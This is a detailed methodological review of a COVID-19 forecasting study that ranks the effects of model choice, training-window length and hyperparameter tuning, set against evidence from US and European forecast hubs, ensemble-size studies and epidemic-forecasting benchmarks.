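Zhao and colleagues used daily counts of new cases and deaths in California, New York, Texas, Minnesota and Hawaii, up to 15 May 2021. Daily cases peaked at 62,168 in California but only 483 in Hawaii, which reported no deaths on at least half of all days. For each state, they forecast cases and deaths 7 days ahead (9 to 15 May) and 28 days ahead (18 April to 15 May).

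The study used one model from each of three families: SARIMA, the compartmental model SEIR-HCD, and ACTS, a transformer (a type of neural network that learns which parts of its input to weigh most heavily). The settings it lists allow far more combinations for some models than for others.

| Model | Settings listed | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | $p$, $P$, $q$ and $Q$ from 0 to 4; $d$ of 1 or 2; $D$ from 0 to 2 | 3,750 |
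| SEIR-HCD | three values each for $R_0$, $t_{\text{inc}}$ and $t_{\text{inf}}$; two each for $t_{\text{hosp}}$, $t_{\text{crt}}$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ | 864 |
| ACTS | 600, 1,200 or 1,800 training epochs (passes through the data); hidden size 16 or 32; learning rate 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01 | 18 |

All three training windows ended the day before the first forecast day. The shortest began on 15 December 2020 because vaccines had just appeared. It lasted 145 days for the 7-day forecasts and 124 days for the 28-day forecasts. The middle window lasted 200 days. The longest began with the first case or death in each state and lasted between 390 and 469 days.

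Each model also had its own data preparation and measure of fit. For SARIMA, the researchers applied a Box–Cox transformation to steady the variance, and differenced the series. They fitted SEIR-HCD to cumulative counts by minimising squared errors on a logarithmic scale, then subtracted each day's total from the next to get daily forecasts. They trained ACTS to minimise absolute error. Some of the effect of model choice in this study may therefore come from differences in data preparation and fitting rather than from the models themselves.

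Srivastava, Xu and Prasanna (2021), in *The EpiBench Platform to Propel AI/ML-based Epidemic Forecasting*, compared two versions of their own model for COVID-19 deaths in US states. The versions differed only in whether they smoothed the input data over 7 days or 14, yet the errors of many submissions to the US forecast hub fell between theirs, including some that used deep learning or Bayesian methods. Srivastava and colleagues also point out that many hub teams described their models as SEIR but produced drastically different forecasts. The results of one SEIR model, prepared in one way, therefore cannot represent the whole family.

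ACTS may also have performed worse than it could. Jin and colleagues, who developed it, trained it on all 50 states and the District of Columbia, with added data on demographics, hospital beds and mobility. With that set-up, it beat all the leading forecasters featured by CDC in 13 of 18 tests. Zhao and colleagues left out the additional data and describe using series from only five states. ACTS forecasts by finding similar episodes elsewhere, so using five states instead of 51 regions would give it fewer episodes to choose from.

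### The Accuracy score and the reference settings

The study's main score has the everyday name "Accuracy" but an unusual definition:

$$e_i=\frac{\hat y_i-y_i}{1+y_i},\qquad \text{Accuracy}=1-\sqrt{\frac{e_1^2+e_2^2+\dots+e_n^2}{n}}$$

Here $e_i$ is the relative error on day $i$ of a test period of $n$ days. Adding 1 to the reported count prevents division by zero on days when the count is zero. A perfect forecast scores 1, and the score has no lower limit.

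The score is very sensitive to small errors when counts are low. If Hawaii reports no deaths on a given day and the forecast was 2, the relative error is 2. A week with that one miss and six perfect days has an Accuracy of $1-\sqrt{4/7}=0.24$. The same miss of 2 on a day with 2,000 cases in California would barely change the score. Since the study averages over states, Hawaii's score for deaths counts as much as California's.

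Like MAPE, Accuracy favours low forecasts. Predicting zero every day always scores above 0, while predicting more than about twice the reported count every day scores below 0. During a decline, as in much of the United States in the spring of 2021, this bias penalises any model that forecasts growth.

Zhao and colleagues measured improvement against a reference setting, which combined a 200-day window, the SEIR-HCD model (the middle performer of the three), and the hyperparameters that gave average performance for each model. They changed one choice at a time, keeping the other two at the reference, and recorded the gain of the best option over the reference (improvement) and the gap between the best and worst options (variation).

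Two of these references, the middle model and the average settings, can be known only after scoring every model and setting. Comparing tuned settings with the average may also overstate the benefit of tuning. A forecaster who does not tune would normally use the software's defaults or settings from an earlier paper, and either may be better than the average of a grid that includes many poor combinations.

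The paper is less clear about which model the researchers used when they varied the window and the hyperparameters. They say they kept the other choices at the reference, which taken literally means they used SEIR-HCD for both. But they also define average hyperparameters "for each model", which suggests that they tuned all three models and averaged the gains. The difference matters because SEIR-HCD is a peculiar model for testing either choice.

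### The results

The table shows the average improvement and variation in Accuracy over the five states, in per cent.

| Forecast | Improvement: model | Improvement: window | Improvement: tuning | Variation: model | Variation: window | Variation: tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 7 days | 27.38 | 21.98 | 15.71 | 27.38 | 21.98 | 15.71 |
| Cases, 28 days | 27.96 | 16.44 | 10.33 | 35.50 | 13.97 | 9.28 |
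| Deaths, 7 days | 27.15 | 17.87 | 11.96 | 22.10 | 15.15 | 10.65 |
| Deaths, 28 days | 19.04 | 14.79 | 9.62 | 19.23 | 12.87 | 8.75 |

Model choice improves forecasts by 4 to 12 points more than window choice does. The gap is smallest for deaths at 28 days and largest for cases at 28 days. In all four tasks, window choice improves forecasts by 5 or 6 points more than tuning does.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other scores. The table shows how the gaps change under three of them. Each cell lists the improvement from model choice, window length and tuning, in that order.

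| Forecast | MAE | MSE | RMSLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 7 days | 29.07 / 21.68 / 19.68 | 23.61 / 14.98 / 14.53 | 29.90 / 28.50 / 16.30 |
| Cases, 28 days | 28.43 / 15.54 / 12.74 | 23.41 / 14.06 / 12.93 | 30.43 / 26.81 / 18.23 |
| Deaths, 7 days | 22.86 / 14.95 / 12.97 | 19.72 / 12.68 / 11.74 | 27.69 / 23.36 / 19.69 |
| Deaths, 28 days | 20.70 / 13.49 / 12.08 | 17.83 / 14.72 / 12.27 | 22.64 / 20.54 / 13.35 |

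For cases at 7 days, the window and tuning nearly tie on mean squared error (MSE, the RMSE before taking the square root), at 14.98 and 14.53. On the logarithmic score, RMSLE, the window is almost as important as the model, at 28.50 and 29.90. Someone who cares about large misses in large states would therefore see the model as the leading choice and the other two as minor, while someone who cares about growth rates would see only tuning as minor.

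The order is the same for all seven scores in all four tasks, for both improvement and variation. The 28 agreements in each table are weaker evidence than they sound, because all the scores are calculated from the same forecasts and some are nearly equivalent. The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) is the MAE divided by the average reported count, so within one state and task it always ranks the options as the MAE does. The MSE and the RMSE also give the same ranking as each other. The agreement does show that the order is not an artefact of the odd Accuracy formula.

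### What the percentages measure

Each figure is a separate comparison with the reference, not a share of a total, although Zhao and colleagues describe the figures as the percentage that each choice contributes. They add up to 65% for cases at 7 days and 43% for deaths at 28 days. The remainder up to 100% has no meaning, so it can't be attributed to interactions or chance.

The figures also aren't reductions in forecast error. The researchers discarded infinite scores and SARIMA settings whose fit had failed to converge, then rescaled the remaining scores to run from 0 to 1. The size of a gain therefore depends on the worst remaining score. If the best option has an Accuracy of 0.9, the reference 0.6 and the worst option 0.1, the gain is 0.3 out of a range of 0.8, or 37.5%. If the worst option instead has an Accuracy of −5, the same gain becomes about 5%. Discarding failed fits also makes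 SARIMA look more dependable than a forecaster would find it when a fit fails on the day a forecast is due.

For the other six scores, Zhao and colleagues define improvement as the percentage reduction in error, but here too they normalised the results first. The resulting figures cannot be ordinary reductions, because MSE is the square of RMSE and so must fall by at least as large a percentage. If the best option in a state cuts the RMSE by 20%, it cuts the MSE by 36% (0.8² is 0.64). Yet in 10 of the 12 comparisons they report a smaller figure for MSE than for RMSE, for example 23.61 against 28.52 for model choice in 7-day case forecasts.

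The results therefore show which of the three choices had larger effects within a task, assuming that the same rescaling applied to all three. They don't support a claim such as "choosing the right model reduces the error by 27%". Comparing effect sizes between tasks is also risky, because each task may have its own scale.

### An earlier study with the same design

The method closely resembles that of *Complexity vs. Performance* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2017), which examined cloud services that train machine-learning models for their customers. Some of these services make every decision automatically, and others let the user choose. The aim was to find which user decisions matter most. Zhao and colleagues do not cite this paper, so the connection is an inference from the shared design and the similar way both papers state their conclusions.

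Yao and colleagues tested six services and one ordinary software library on 119 datasets from medicine, finance, computer games and other fields. Every task was to sort items into two classes. They considered three controls: feature selection (which columns of the data to use, and how to scale them), the type of classifier, and the classifier's parameters, which this report calls hyperparameters. The baseline was logistic regression, a simple and widely used classifier, with the service's default parameters and no feature selection. They changed one control at a time and measured the F-score, which combines the share of flagged items that belonged to the target class with the share of that class that was flagged.

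Choosing the best classifier for each dataset raised the F-score by 14.6% on average, compared with 6.1% for feature selection and 3.4% for parameter tuning. On Microsoft's service, which offered the most choice, the gain from choosing the classifier was 22.4%. In the COVID-19 study, which varied training-window length instead of feature selection, model choice also had the largest effect, followed by window length and then parameter tuning.

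The earlier study is more reliable because it uses 119 unrelated datasets, while the COVID-19 study uses 20 closely related series and horizons, and because its reference was fixed without looking at the results. As in the COVID-19 study, though, its gains include some luck, because Yao and colleagues define optimised performance as the highest score on the test set. They also tuned parameters only for the reference classifier, logistic regression, and its 3.4% gain from tuning may be unusually low.

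Other work on classification suggests that this benefit from tuning is fairly typical. *Data-driven Advice for Applying Machine Learning to Bioinformatics Problems* (2017) compared each tuned algorithm with its own default settings and found that tuning often added 3 to 5% to accuracy, and in some cases 50%. Choosing the best algorithm and tuning it gave about 20% more than the average result. The benefit varies with the model. In *Artificial Intelligence for early detection of circulatory shock in ICU patients* (2026), tuning helped a neural network most and made almost no difference to logistic regression or a random forest (a collection of decision trees).

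Epidemic forecasting differs from classification, most obviously because the future may not resemble the training data. The classification studies make it more plausible that model choice matters more than tuning, but they have no counterpart to window length, so they provide no evidence of how its effect compares with the other two.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

Each state and task has a single test period. The 7-day test is the last week of the 28-day test, so all the testing covers four weeks of one spring. Both forecast origins were Saturdays, and Srivastava and colleagues found that their model's errors varied considerably with the weekday of the forecast. The study doesn't show whether the ranking would have been the same in November 2020, when cases were climbing. Repeating the forecasts from many origins could have answered this with little computation, since ACTS needed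 only about a quarter of a second for each pass through the data.

Zhao and colleagues also appear to have picked the best options on the same days they used to score them. They describe the last 7 or 28 days as testing data and, in the same sentence, as held back for validation, and they mention no other held-out period. With one short test period, the best-scoring setting may have won by chance. This can easily happen even with more data. In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026), a study of a medical classification problem, five settings of one simple classifier scored within 0.014 of each other, and four of them ranked first in at least one of five rounds of selection.

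This bias should help tuning more than the other two choices, because the study compared only three models and three windows, but tried hundreds or thousands of settings for two of the models. Tuning still came last, even though it was measured against a generous reference. This result is the study's best evidence for its conclusion that model choice matters more than tuning.

The evidence is weaker because it is unclear what tuning SEIR-HCD involved. The model's listed "hyperparameters" are quantities that the researchers also fitted to the data using L-BFGS-B, an algorithm that improves a set of values step by step within fixed limits. *Epidemic analysis of COVID-19 Outbreak and Counter-Measures in France* (Unlu, Léger and colleagues, 2020), which the study cites for this model, treats the same quantities simply as parameters to fit. If the 864 combinations were starting points for the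 algorithm, many would have led to the same fitted model and forecast, so tuning would look unimportant whatever its real value. If the listed values were limits for the search, there was no grid of 864 combinations.

#### The training windows

The shortest training window was 124 days, so the study compared about four months of data with six and a half months and with more than a year. It doesn't show whether windows of a few weeks, which many forecasters use, do better. McDonald and colleagues, for instance, trained on 21 days of data.

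All the windows end on the same date, so longer ones include earlier periods of the epidemic. Extending the shortest window to 200 days adds the autumn surge of 2020. Extending it back to the first case adds the spring of 2020, when tests were scarce and reported cases were a small fraction of infections. A gain or loss in accuracy may come from those particular months rather than from the amount of data.

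The training window affected SEIR-HCD differently from the other models. Zhao and colleagues set its optimisation period to 21 days and gave the most recent days the most weight. Their method probably resembled that of *SEIR-HCD Model*, a public notebook with a very similar recipe, which simulates the epidemic from the first day of the data but compares the simulation with reported counts only over the last 14 days. Adding older data to such a model changes the date on which the simulated epidemic begins, without increasing the number of days used to fit it.

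Zhao and colleagues began each simulation with one infected person and everyone else susceptible. If the simulation starts with the training window, the shortest option assumes that only one Californian was infected on 15 December 2020, when the state was reporting tens of thousands of new cases a day. The model then has 145 days to reach the roughly 3.8 million cases that California had recorded by May 2021, compared with 469 days for the longest window, and the fitted reproduction number has to change to compensate. Unlu and colleagues had warned that starting with a single hypothetical infected individual "may greatly lower the accuracy", and instead estimated the initial number of infections from deaths.

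The values of $R_0$ are also a problem. They range from 1.2 to 7.0 and stay constant through each simulation, and the simulated epidemic grows while $R_0S$ exceeds 1. By May 2021, recorded cases amounted to about a tenth of California's population and a similar or smaller share in the other four states. If the model counts every infection as a recorded case, as the notebook does, then $S$ is about 0.9 when the simulation matches the data, and $R_0S$ is at least 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. The model can then only forecast growth, although cases were mostly falling that month. Unlu and colleagues avoided this by using two reproduction numbers for France, which they estimated at 3.56 before the lockdown and 0.74 during it.

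SEIR-HCD was still the middle model of the three, so it was the reference. Because it can hardly forecast a decline, replacing it with a model that can should improve accuracy a lot, and that improvement would appear as the effect of model choice. The effect is real, but a competent forecaster in May 2021 would probably have dropped this version of the model, or let its reproduction number vary, before making any comparisons.

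The design also cannot reveal whether the best window length depends on the model. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023), which estimated current case numbers from incomplete reports, found such a dependence. Parametric models, which assume a fixed shape for the epidemic curve, did better with 60 days of data than with 30, while more flexible models did better with 30. An average over both kinds of model could show no effect of window length.

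Zhao and colleagues leave out the results a forecaster could use most. They report that SEIR-HCD ranked between SARIMA and ACTS, but not which of those two was best or which of the three training windows produced the most accurate forecasts. They also include no naive baseline, so repeating last week's counts might have been more accurate than all three models.

### Do larger gains bring larger losses?

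Zhao and colleagues also argue that the choices that can improve a forecast most are the ones that can damage it most, so a forecaster who concentrates on the model takes a greater risk. The COVID-19 study supports this, since model choice produced the largest improvement and the largest variation, window length the second largest of each, and tuning the smallest. Yao and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about the cloud services, where more control brought both better and worse results.

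Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Variation runs from the worst option to the best, so it already contains the improvement:

$$\text{variation}=\text{gain above the reference}+\text{loss below the reference}$$

If three choices had gains of 10, 5 and 1 points and a possible loss of 4 points each, their variations (gain plus loss) would be 14, 9 and 5. The variations would rank in the same order as the gains even though a bad decision would lose the same amount each time. Gain and variation would have a correlation of about 0.7 even if gains and losses were unrelated and equally variable. Supporting the claim requires comparing gains with losses, but Zhao and colleagues report only gains and variations.

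The losses can't be found by subtracting the improvements from the variations, because the two sets of figures must be on different scales. For the window in 28-day case forecasts, the variation in Accuracy is 13.97 but the improvement is 16.44. The improvement also exceeds the variation for both the window and tuning with every score and in every task, except Accuracy for cases at 7 days. On a single scale, an improvement over a reference can't exceed the gap between the best and worst options if the reference is one of them. One set of figures may be percentages of the reference score and the other differences in points.

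In the exception (7-day case forecasts), improvement and variation in Accuracy are identical to two decimals for all three choices. If both are on the same scale, the reference must have been the worst option every time, but it was chosen to be a middle model with average settings. If the scales differ, the match would be a remarkable coincidence. The most likely explanation is a copying error, and the row is unchanged in the version that Zhao and colleagues published in the proceedings of a data-mining conference. Readers can't tell which set of numbers is right. The order of the three choices in the other rows doesn't depend on this row.

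Yao and colleagues provide better evidence that poor decisions substantially reduce performance. On Microsoft's service, the reference classifier with default settings had an average F-score of about 0.66. The average ranged from 0.49 to 0.75 across all the configurations they tried, so the worst was further from the reference than the best was. Varying the classifier alone accounted for more than 80% of that range.

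They also found that trying just a few classifiers reduces the risk. On Microsoft's service, a user who tries three random classifiers and keeps the best one gets an average F-score of 0.76, 5% below the result of trying every classifier available. This figure is somewhat optimistic because "best" again means best on the test set. A forecaster would have to choose a model using past data, and during an epidemic the model that did best last month may be the wrong one for the next month.

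## Choosing the model

Zhao and colleagues compared three models over four weeks of one spring. The forecast hubs compared dozens of models on the same targets for a year or more, which provides much better evidence of how much model choice affects accuracy. However, a hub model's score also reflects the team's training window, hyperparameter settings, extra data and any manual adjustments.

### The spread between models

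Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of weekly deaths that teams submitted to the US hub from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The 28 models included the hub's own baseline and ensemble. The baseline had a higher WIS than 18 of the other 27 models. The table shows scores for a selection of models, averaged over the 50 states and horizons of one to four weeks. Relative scores compare each model with the baseline.

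| Model | Relative WIS | Relative MAE | Counts inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes (best single model) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 0.70 | 86% |
| LANL-GrowthRate | 0.85 | 0.91 | 83% |
| CU-select | 0.92 | 0.89 | 72% |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 1.02 | 0.85 | 34% |
| PSI-DRAFT (second worst) | 1.51 | 1.27 | 34% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 (worst) | 3.17 | 2.74 | 87% |

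Among the 26 models other than the baseline and the hub ensemble, the median relative WIS is 0.89, and half have values between 0.75 and 1.05. A forecaster who replaced a median model with the best one would have lowered the WIS by 29%. Switching to PSI-DRAFT instead would have raised it by 71%, so the possible loss, which Zhao and colleagues didn't report, was larger than the possible gain.

The model epiforecasts-ensemble1 had the worst WIS, more than three times the baseline's, yet its 95% intervals contained 87% of the reported counts, a higher share than for most models. This suggests that most of its forecasts were reasonable and a few had very large errors. Covid19Sim-Simulator's point forecasts were 15% better than the baseline's, but its intervals were so narrow that its WIS was slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues scored only point forecasts, so this model would have looked like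 a good choice by their measure.

For cases, few models were worth choosing over the baseline, which forecasts the same number of cases as last week. Lopez and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million US forecasts, about 9.4 million of them for individual counties, made by 24 teams between July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 of 22 did for the country as a whole. They write in their abstract that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, but these counts don't support that.

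The difference between deaths and cases probably arises because case counts give early warning of deaths. Every death model in Cramer and colleagues' comparison used case counts as an input, except PSI-DRAFT, the two naive models and the ensemble.

In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) evaluated 29 models from the European hub over the year from March 2021. They scored each model separately by country, horizon and target (cases or deaths). The median relative WIS was 1.04, and the middle half of the scores ran from 0.82 to 1.36. This range is wider than the US one partly because it includes differences between countries, horizons and targets, which the US figures average out. The European ensemble's median score was 0.71.

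### How rankings change with time, place and horizon

The order of the models changed often over the 18 months, which an average does not show. Cramer and colleagues ranked the models separately for each combination of place, week and horizon. Every model, even those with the worst averages, made the best forecast for some of these combinations. PSI-DRAFT and another model, JHUAPL-Bucky, tended to rank in either the top or bottom quarter. Their forecasts were overconfident, so their WIS was often either very good or very bad.

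A few models did keep their position. Cramer and colleagues divided the pandemic into four phases, and UMass-MechBayes was the only single model to rank among the three most accurate in three of them. A forecaster who noticed its good record early and stayed with it would have done well, but such a model is much easier to identify at the end of the pandemic than six months into it.

Accuracy also varied by location. The ensemble beat the baseline for deaths in all 55 places, which no individual model did. Its relative WIS was about 0.4 in New York, New Jersey and Indiana, but 0.9 in Vermont, where weekly deaths were few and much of their variation was due to chance. Lopez and colleagues similarly found that most case models improved on the baseline more in large places than in small ones. LANL-GrowthRate, for example, beat the baseline for the nation and the states but did worse than it in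 smaller counties. A model's good national record could therefore have misled a health officer in a small county.

A good model can improve on the baseline more at longer horizons. For US deaths one week ahead, 11 models had a lower average WIS than the baseline, and the best model's was 30% lower. Four weeks ahead, 19 models had a lower average WIS than the baseline, and the best model's was 43% lower. All the models were less accurate at the longer horizon, but the baseline worsened faster because it predicts no change for a month.

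Case forecasts showed the opposite trend in Europe. The ensemble's median relative WIS rose from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four weeks, while for deaths it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. Sherratt and colleagues point out that one COVID-19 infection typically leads to the next in less than a week. A case forecast for more than two weeks ahead is therefore valid only if transmission and testing stay much the same. If either changes, a better description of past transmission is of limited help.

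Lopez and colleagues also compared forecasts of US cases across phases of the epidemic. They classed a week as "increasing" if the estimated reproduction number had at least a 90% probability of exceeding 1, and as "decreasing" if it had at least a 90% probability of being below 1. The periods between were peaks or low points. Most models scored better than the baseline's overall average at peaks and low points, and worse during rises and falls.

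The baseline predicts no change, yet it did well when cases were changing because its intervals were wide, while most teams' were too narrow. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50%. Forecasts of a clear increase were most common for peak weeks, when the increase was ending. A forecaster choosing a model for a surge should therefore check its interval coverage in earlier surges as well as its average error.

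Only two case models, the hub ensemble and LNQ-ens1, beat the baseline in all four phases. LNQ-ens1 combined three machine-learning models, and its team adjusted the weights by hand each week. It had the best scores on most measures, but the team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Lopez and colleagues couldn't determine whether its success came from one of the three models, its data or the weekly adjustments.

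### Model family and particular model

*The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* compares the accuracy of different kinds of model, using 181,851 predictions that 47 models made for the European hub between March 2021 and March 2023. The study sorts the models into five groups: agent-based (which simulate individual people), mechanistic, semi-mechanistic, statistical and other. It scores the forecasts on the logarithmic scale.

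There was little systematic difference between the model families after adjusting for target difficulty. Models that forecast for only one location did slightly better than those covering several, but the evidence for this was weak. A team working on one country may know its reporting system better or may have more time to check each forecast. Neither the family nor the number of locations explained most of the variation, and models differed substantially for reasons the study could not identify.

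The two studies compared different things, so this result need not contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding that the choice of model matters most. Models within a family can differ more than the averages of two families do. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* lists relative WIS values for forecasts of hospital admissions from FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge. Among the higher-ranked models of 2021–22, three statistical models scored 0.74, 0.93 and 1.03, and two mechanistic models scored 0.83 and 1.02. The group averages differ by only about 0.03, while scores within the statistical group differ by up to 0.29. In the US death forecasts, two variants of the SEIR design, IHME-SEIR and UCLA-SuEIR, had relative WIS values of 0.79 and 1.37.

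Zhao and colleagues tested only one model from each family, so their result cannot separate the effect of the family from that of the particular model. Both studies can be right if accuracy depends heavily on the particular model and only slightly on its family. In that case, a forecaster would do better to test several specific models on past data than to follow a rule such as "use a mechanistic model", which would leave most of the difference in accuracy to chance.

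The European study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for one model family, because its 47 models were spread over five groups, leaving few in some of them. Averaging over two years may also hide advantages that appear only in some circumstances. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, tested 14 models on 324 simulated outbreaks that differed in disease characteristics and public health response. Mechanistic models improved relative to statistical ones when the horizon lengthened from 7 to 14 days, and accuracy also depended on how fast the disease was spreading at the time. Every model faced the same outbreaks, which avoids the problem of teams choosing their own targets. However, simulated epidemics follow the simulator's rules, which may favour models built on similar rules.

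*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found, much as the European study did, that no type of model was consistently best. It analysed six seasons of forecasts of influenza-like illness (2014/15 to 2019/20) and four of hospital admissions (2021/22 to 2024/25). Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models in the first six seasons, but not in the last four. One possible reason is that influenza-like illness had a long record of regular winters to learn from, whereas admissions were a new target and the pandemic had disrupted the usual seasonal pattern.

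Hines and colleagues also found that teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, with statistically significant correlations in four seasons. Experience may well improve forecasts, since a team learns what to expect from the data and which of its settings work poorly. But weaker teams may also be more likely to drop out, which would produce the same correlation even if no team improved. In either case, some of the accuracy credited to a model in a hub evaluation is due to the team running it.

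Extra data don't explain the differences either. Of the seven single models with a relative WIS of 0.75 or less for US deaths, four used information beyond reported cases, admissions and deaths, such as mobility or demographic data, and three did not. Cramer and colleagues note that the hub collected forecasts for immediate use and never asked teams to submit versions with one feature removed, so the archive can't be used to determine which features improved accuracy. Teams also changed their models over time while keeping the same names.

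### Published methods against a naive forecast

Lyu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in SPATIALEPIBENCH, a benchmark released in May 2026, by running every method themselves under the same conditions. They tested 11 neural-network methods that use data from neighbouring regions and two methods that treat each region separately: ARIMA (SARIMA without the seasonal terms) and DLinear (a simple model that splits a series into trend and seasonal parts). The 11 datasets covered cases, deaths, hospital use, test positivity and influenza-like illness, with forecast horizons from one day to four weeks.

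Every method was less accurate than the last observed value more than half the time, and most had considerably higher average errors. On weekly US influenza data, all of them were less accurate than the last value one week ahead, and some were slightly more accurate at four weeks. During outbreaks, when a forecast of no change should fail, all but two methods still did significantly worse than the last value, with errors up to 12% higher, and all of them strongly underpredicted the rise.

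Lyu and colleagues then tried to improve the networks with epidemiological knowledge by correcting for the day of the week, removing zeros and outliers from the training target, or training the network alongside a small compartmental model. Some additions cut the error of a particular method on a particular dataset by more than 20%, but an addition chosen without testing was more likely to harm the forecast. Picking the best combination for every method and dataset lowered the RMSE by 9% on average. Many methods were still less accurate than the last-value forecast, even though picking this way assumes that the forecaster already knows which combination will work. Information about neighbouring regions did not consistently help either. An AI-written model in the same study beat the last-value forecast on six of the 11 datasets, and kept much of its advantage when Lyu and colleagues removed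 all the parts that used geography.

These results are much worse than those of the better death models in the US hub, for several likely reasons. The networks had only past values of the series they were forecasting and a map of neighbouring regions, so a network forecasting deaths could not use case counts. Lyu and colleagues held out 20 of the 100 observations in each training window for validation, which left very few for fitting a large network. They also chose the hyperparameters on the first training window and never retuned them. However, they used final data, which should have made the methods look more accurate. A forecaster who trains a recent neural network from a research paper on a few months of data may well do worse than someone who repeats the latest count.

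### Combining models instead of choosing one

A forecaster can avoid much of this risk by running several models and combining their forecasts. The hubs usually combine them one quantile at a time. Suppose five models give medians of 200, 210, 220, 230 and 900 for next week's cases. The median of these values is 220, while the mean is 352, which is far from what four of the five models predict. The ensemble also takes the median of the models' values for the lower and upper ends of each prediction interval, and the results form a complete probabilistic forecast.

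The European hub's ensemble used the mean of the submitted forecasts until July 2021, when it switched to the median after a few outlying submissions had made its intervals extremely wide. Sherratt and colleagues later compared both methods over the whole year. For deaths one week ahead, the unweighted mean had 1.81 times the baseline's error and the median had 0.61 times. For cases four weeks ahead, the figures were 1.12 and 0.78. The mean was slightly better for cases one week ahead (0.61 against 0.64), but the median avoided the mean's very poor results.

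In the US death forecasts, the ensemble's relative WIS was 0.61, slightly better than the best single model's 0.63 and 31% below the median model's score. Combining models therefore improved accuracy at least as much as picking the best of 26 models with hindsight, without requiring anyone to know in advance which one that would be. The ensemble made the single best forecast for a target less often than any other model, but it scored well overall because it was in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, which no other model was.

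The ensemble can still do worse than most individual models. Its four-week-ahead death forecasts were worst for a week in early December 2020, and 15 of 26 models did better for that week. The median forecast underestimates a rise when most models do.

#### Why the benefit levels off

Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, attribute the small lead of ensembles over the best single models to shared errors. In a subset of the US hub's case models, they found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the models' errors. When they sorted the models into four clusters, the average correlation within a cluster was 0.91. Most teams used similar data and a few basic methods, so their models tended to be wrong at the same time.

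A short calculation shows the consequence. Suppose $N$ models have no systematic bias, their errors all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the error of their mean forecast is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

Only the second term shrinks as models join. The typical size of the error is the square root of the variance, which gives these values for $\rho=0.6$, relative to a single model:

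| Number of models | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Four models achieve about three-quarters of the error reduction that 28 would. If the errors were independent, 28 models would reduce the error to 0.19 of a single model's. The calculation is for a mean of equally good models, so it only approximates a median of unequal ones, but the result for US deaths was similar. The ensemble's relative MAE was 0.66, which is 0.76 times the median model's 0.87.

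#### How many models, and which ones

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance of combined forecasts*, using case and death forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France from mid-March 2021 to mid-March 2022. For each country and target, they took the models that had submitted forecasts on at least half of the dates and formed every possible ensemble of two or more. They kept the ensembles whose members were all available together for at least half of the period, combined each ensemble's forecasts by taking the median, and compared the scores with those of an ensemble of all available models.

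Ensembles generally became more accurate as they grew, with the largest gains between two and four models. After that, accuracy levelled off or rose slowly, though moderate gains continued for longer for deaths in Poland. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more models beat the naive baseline. Accuracy also varied less between different combinations of models as ensembles grew. Some of this is inevitable, because large ensembles drawn from the same pool share most of their members. If the pool has ten models, any two ensembles of nine share at least eight. But the variation also fell as small ensembles grew, and some of those had no members in common.

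Some small ensembles were more accurate than the full one, so Becker and colleagues tested whether a forecaster could have identified them in advance. At each forecast date, they ranked the models by their scores over the previous four weeks, using only forecasts whose outcomes were already known. They then combined the forecasts of the top 3, 5, 8 or 10 models using a mean or a median, weighting the models equally or giving more weight to those with the best recent scores.

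On average over the five countries, these selected ensembles scored about the same as the ensemble of all models. Each method tended to improve forecasts in some countries and worsen them in others. Selection more often made death forecasts worse, and the largest losses were also for deaths. When Becker and colleagues added countries with fewer models, the results were slightly less favourable to selection.

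Cases in Poland were the clearest exception, as selection improved those forecasts, especially when combined with a weighted median. Becker and colleagues found nothing unusual in the selected models or their weights, and suggest that the improvement may be due to chance. With ten combinations of country and target, and several ways of selecting and weighting, one consistent success is not strong evidence. The general failure of selection fits the changing rankings in the US hub, since the best model of the past four weeks may have ranked first because of conditions that are about to end.

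Mixing model families did not clearly help either. Ensembles containing two or more families performed about as well as those made from one, although there were few single-family ensembles. Accuracy also did not rise with the average distance between the members' predictions. Dudley and Eisenberg, however, recommend building models whose errors differ from those of the existing ensemble, and giving such models more weight. Their advice is compatible with Becker and colleagues' results. A model helps an ensemble by being reasonably accurate and wrong at different times from the others, and neither the number of families nor the distance between predictions measures that exactly. Models from different families may still make the same mistakes, particularly if they use the same data, and two predictions may be far apart merely because one is wrong.

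Becker and colleagues recommend that organisers of forecasting hubs collect about four to six models and combine them with an unweighted median. The advice also suits a single team that can run several models, but it assumes that all the models are reasonable. The European pool contained no clearly poor models over the year, so the study could not show whether removing a poor model would help.

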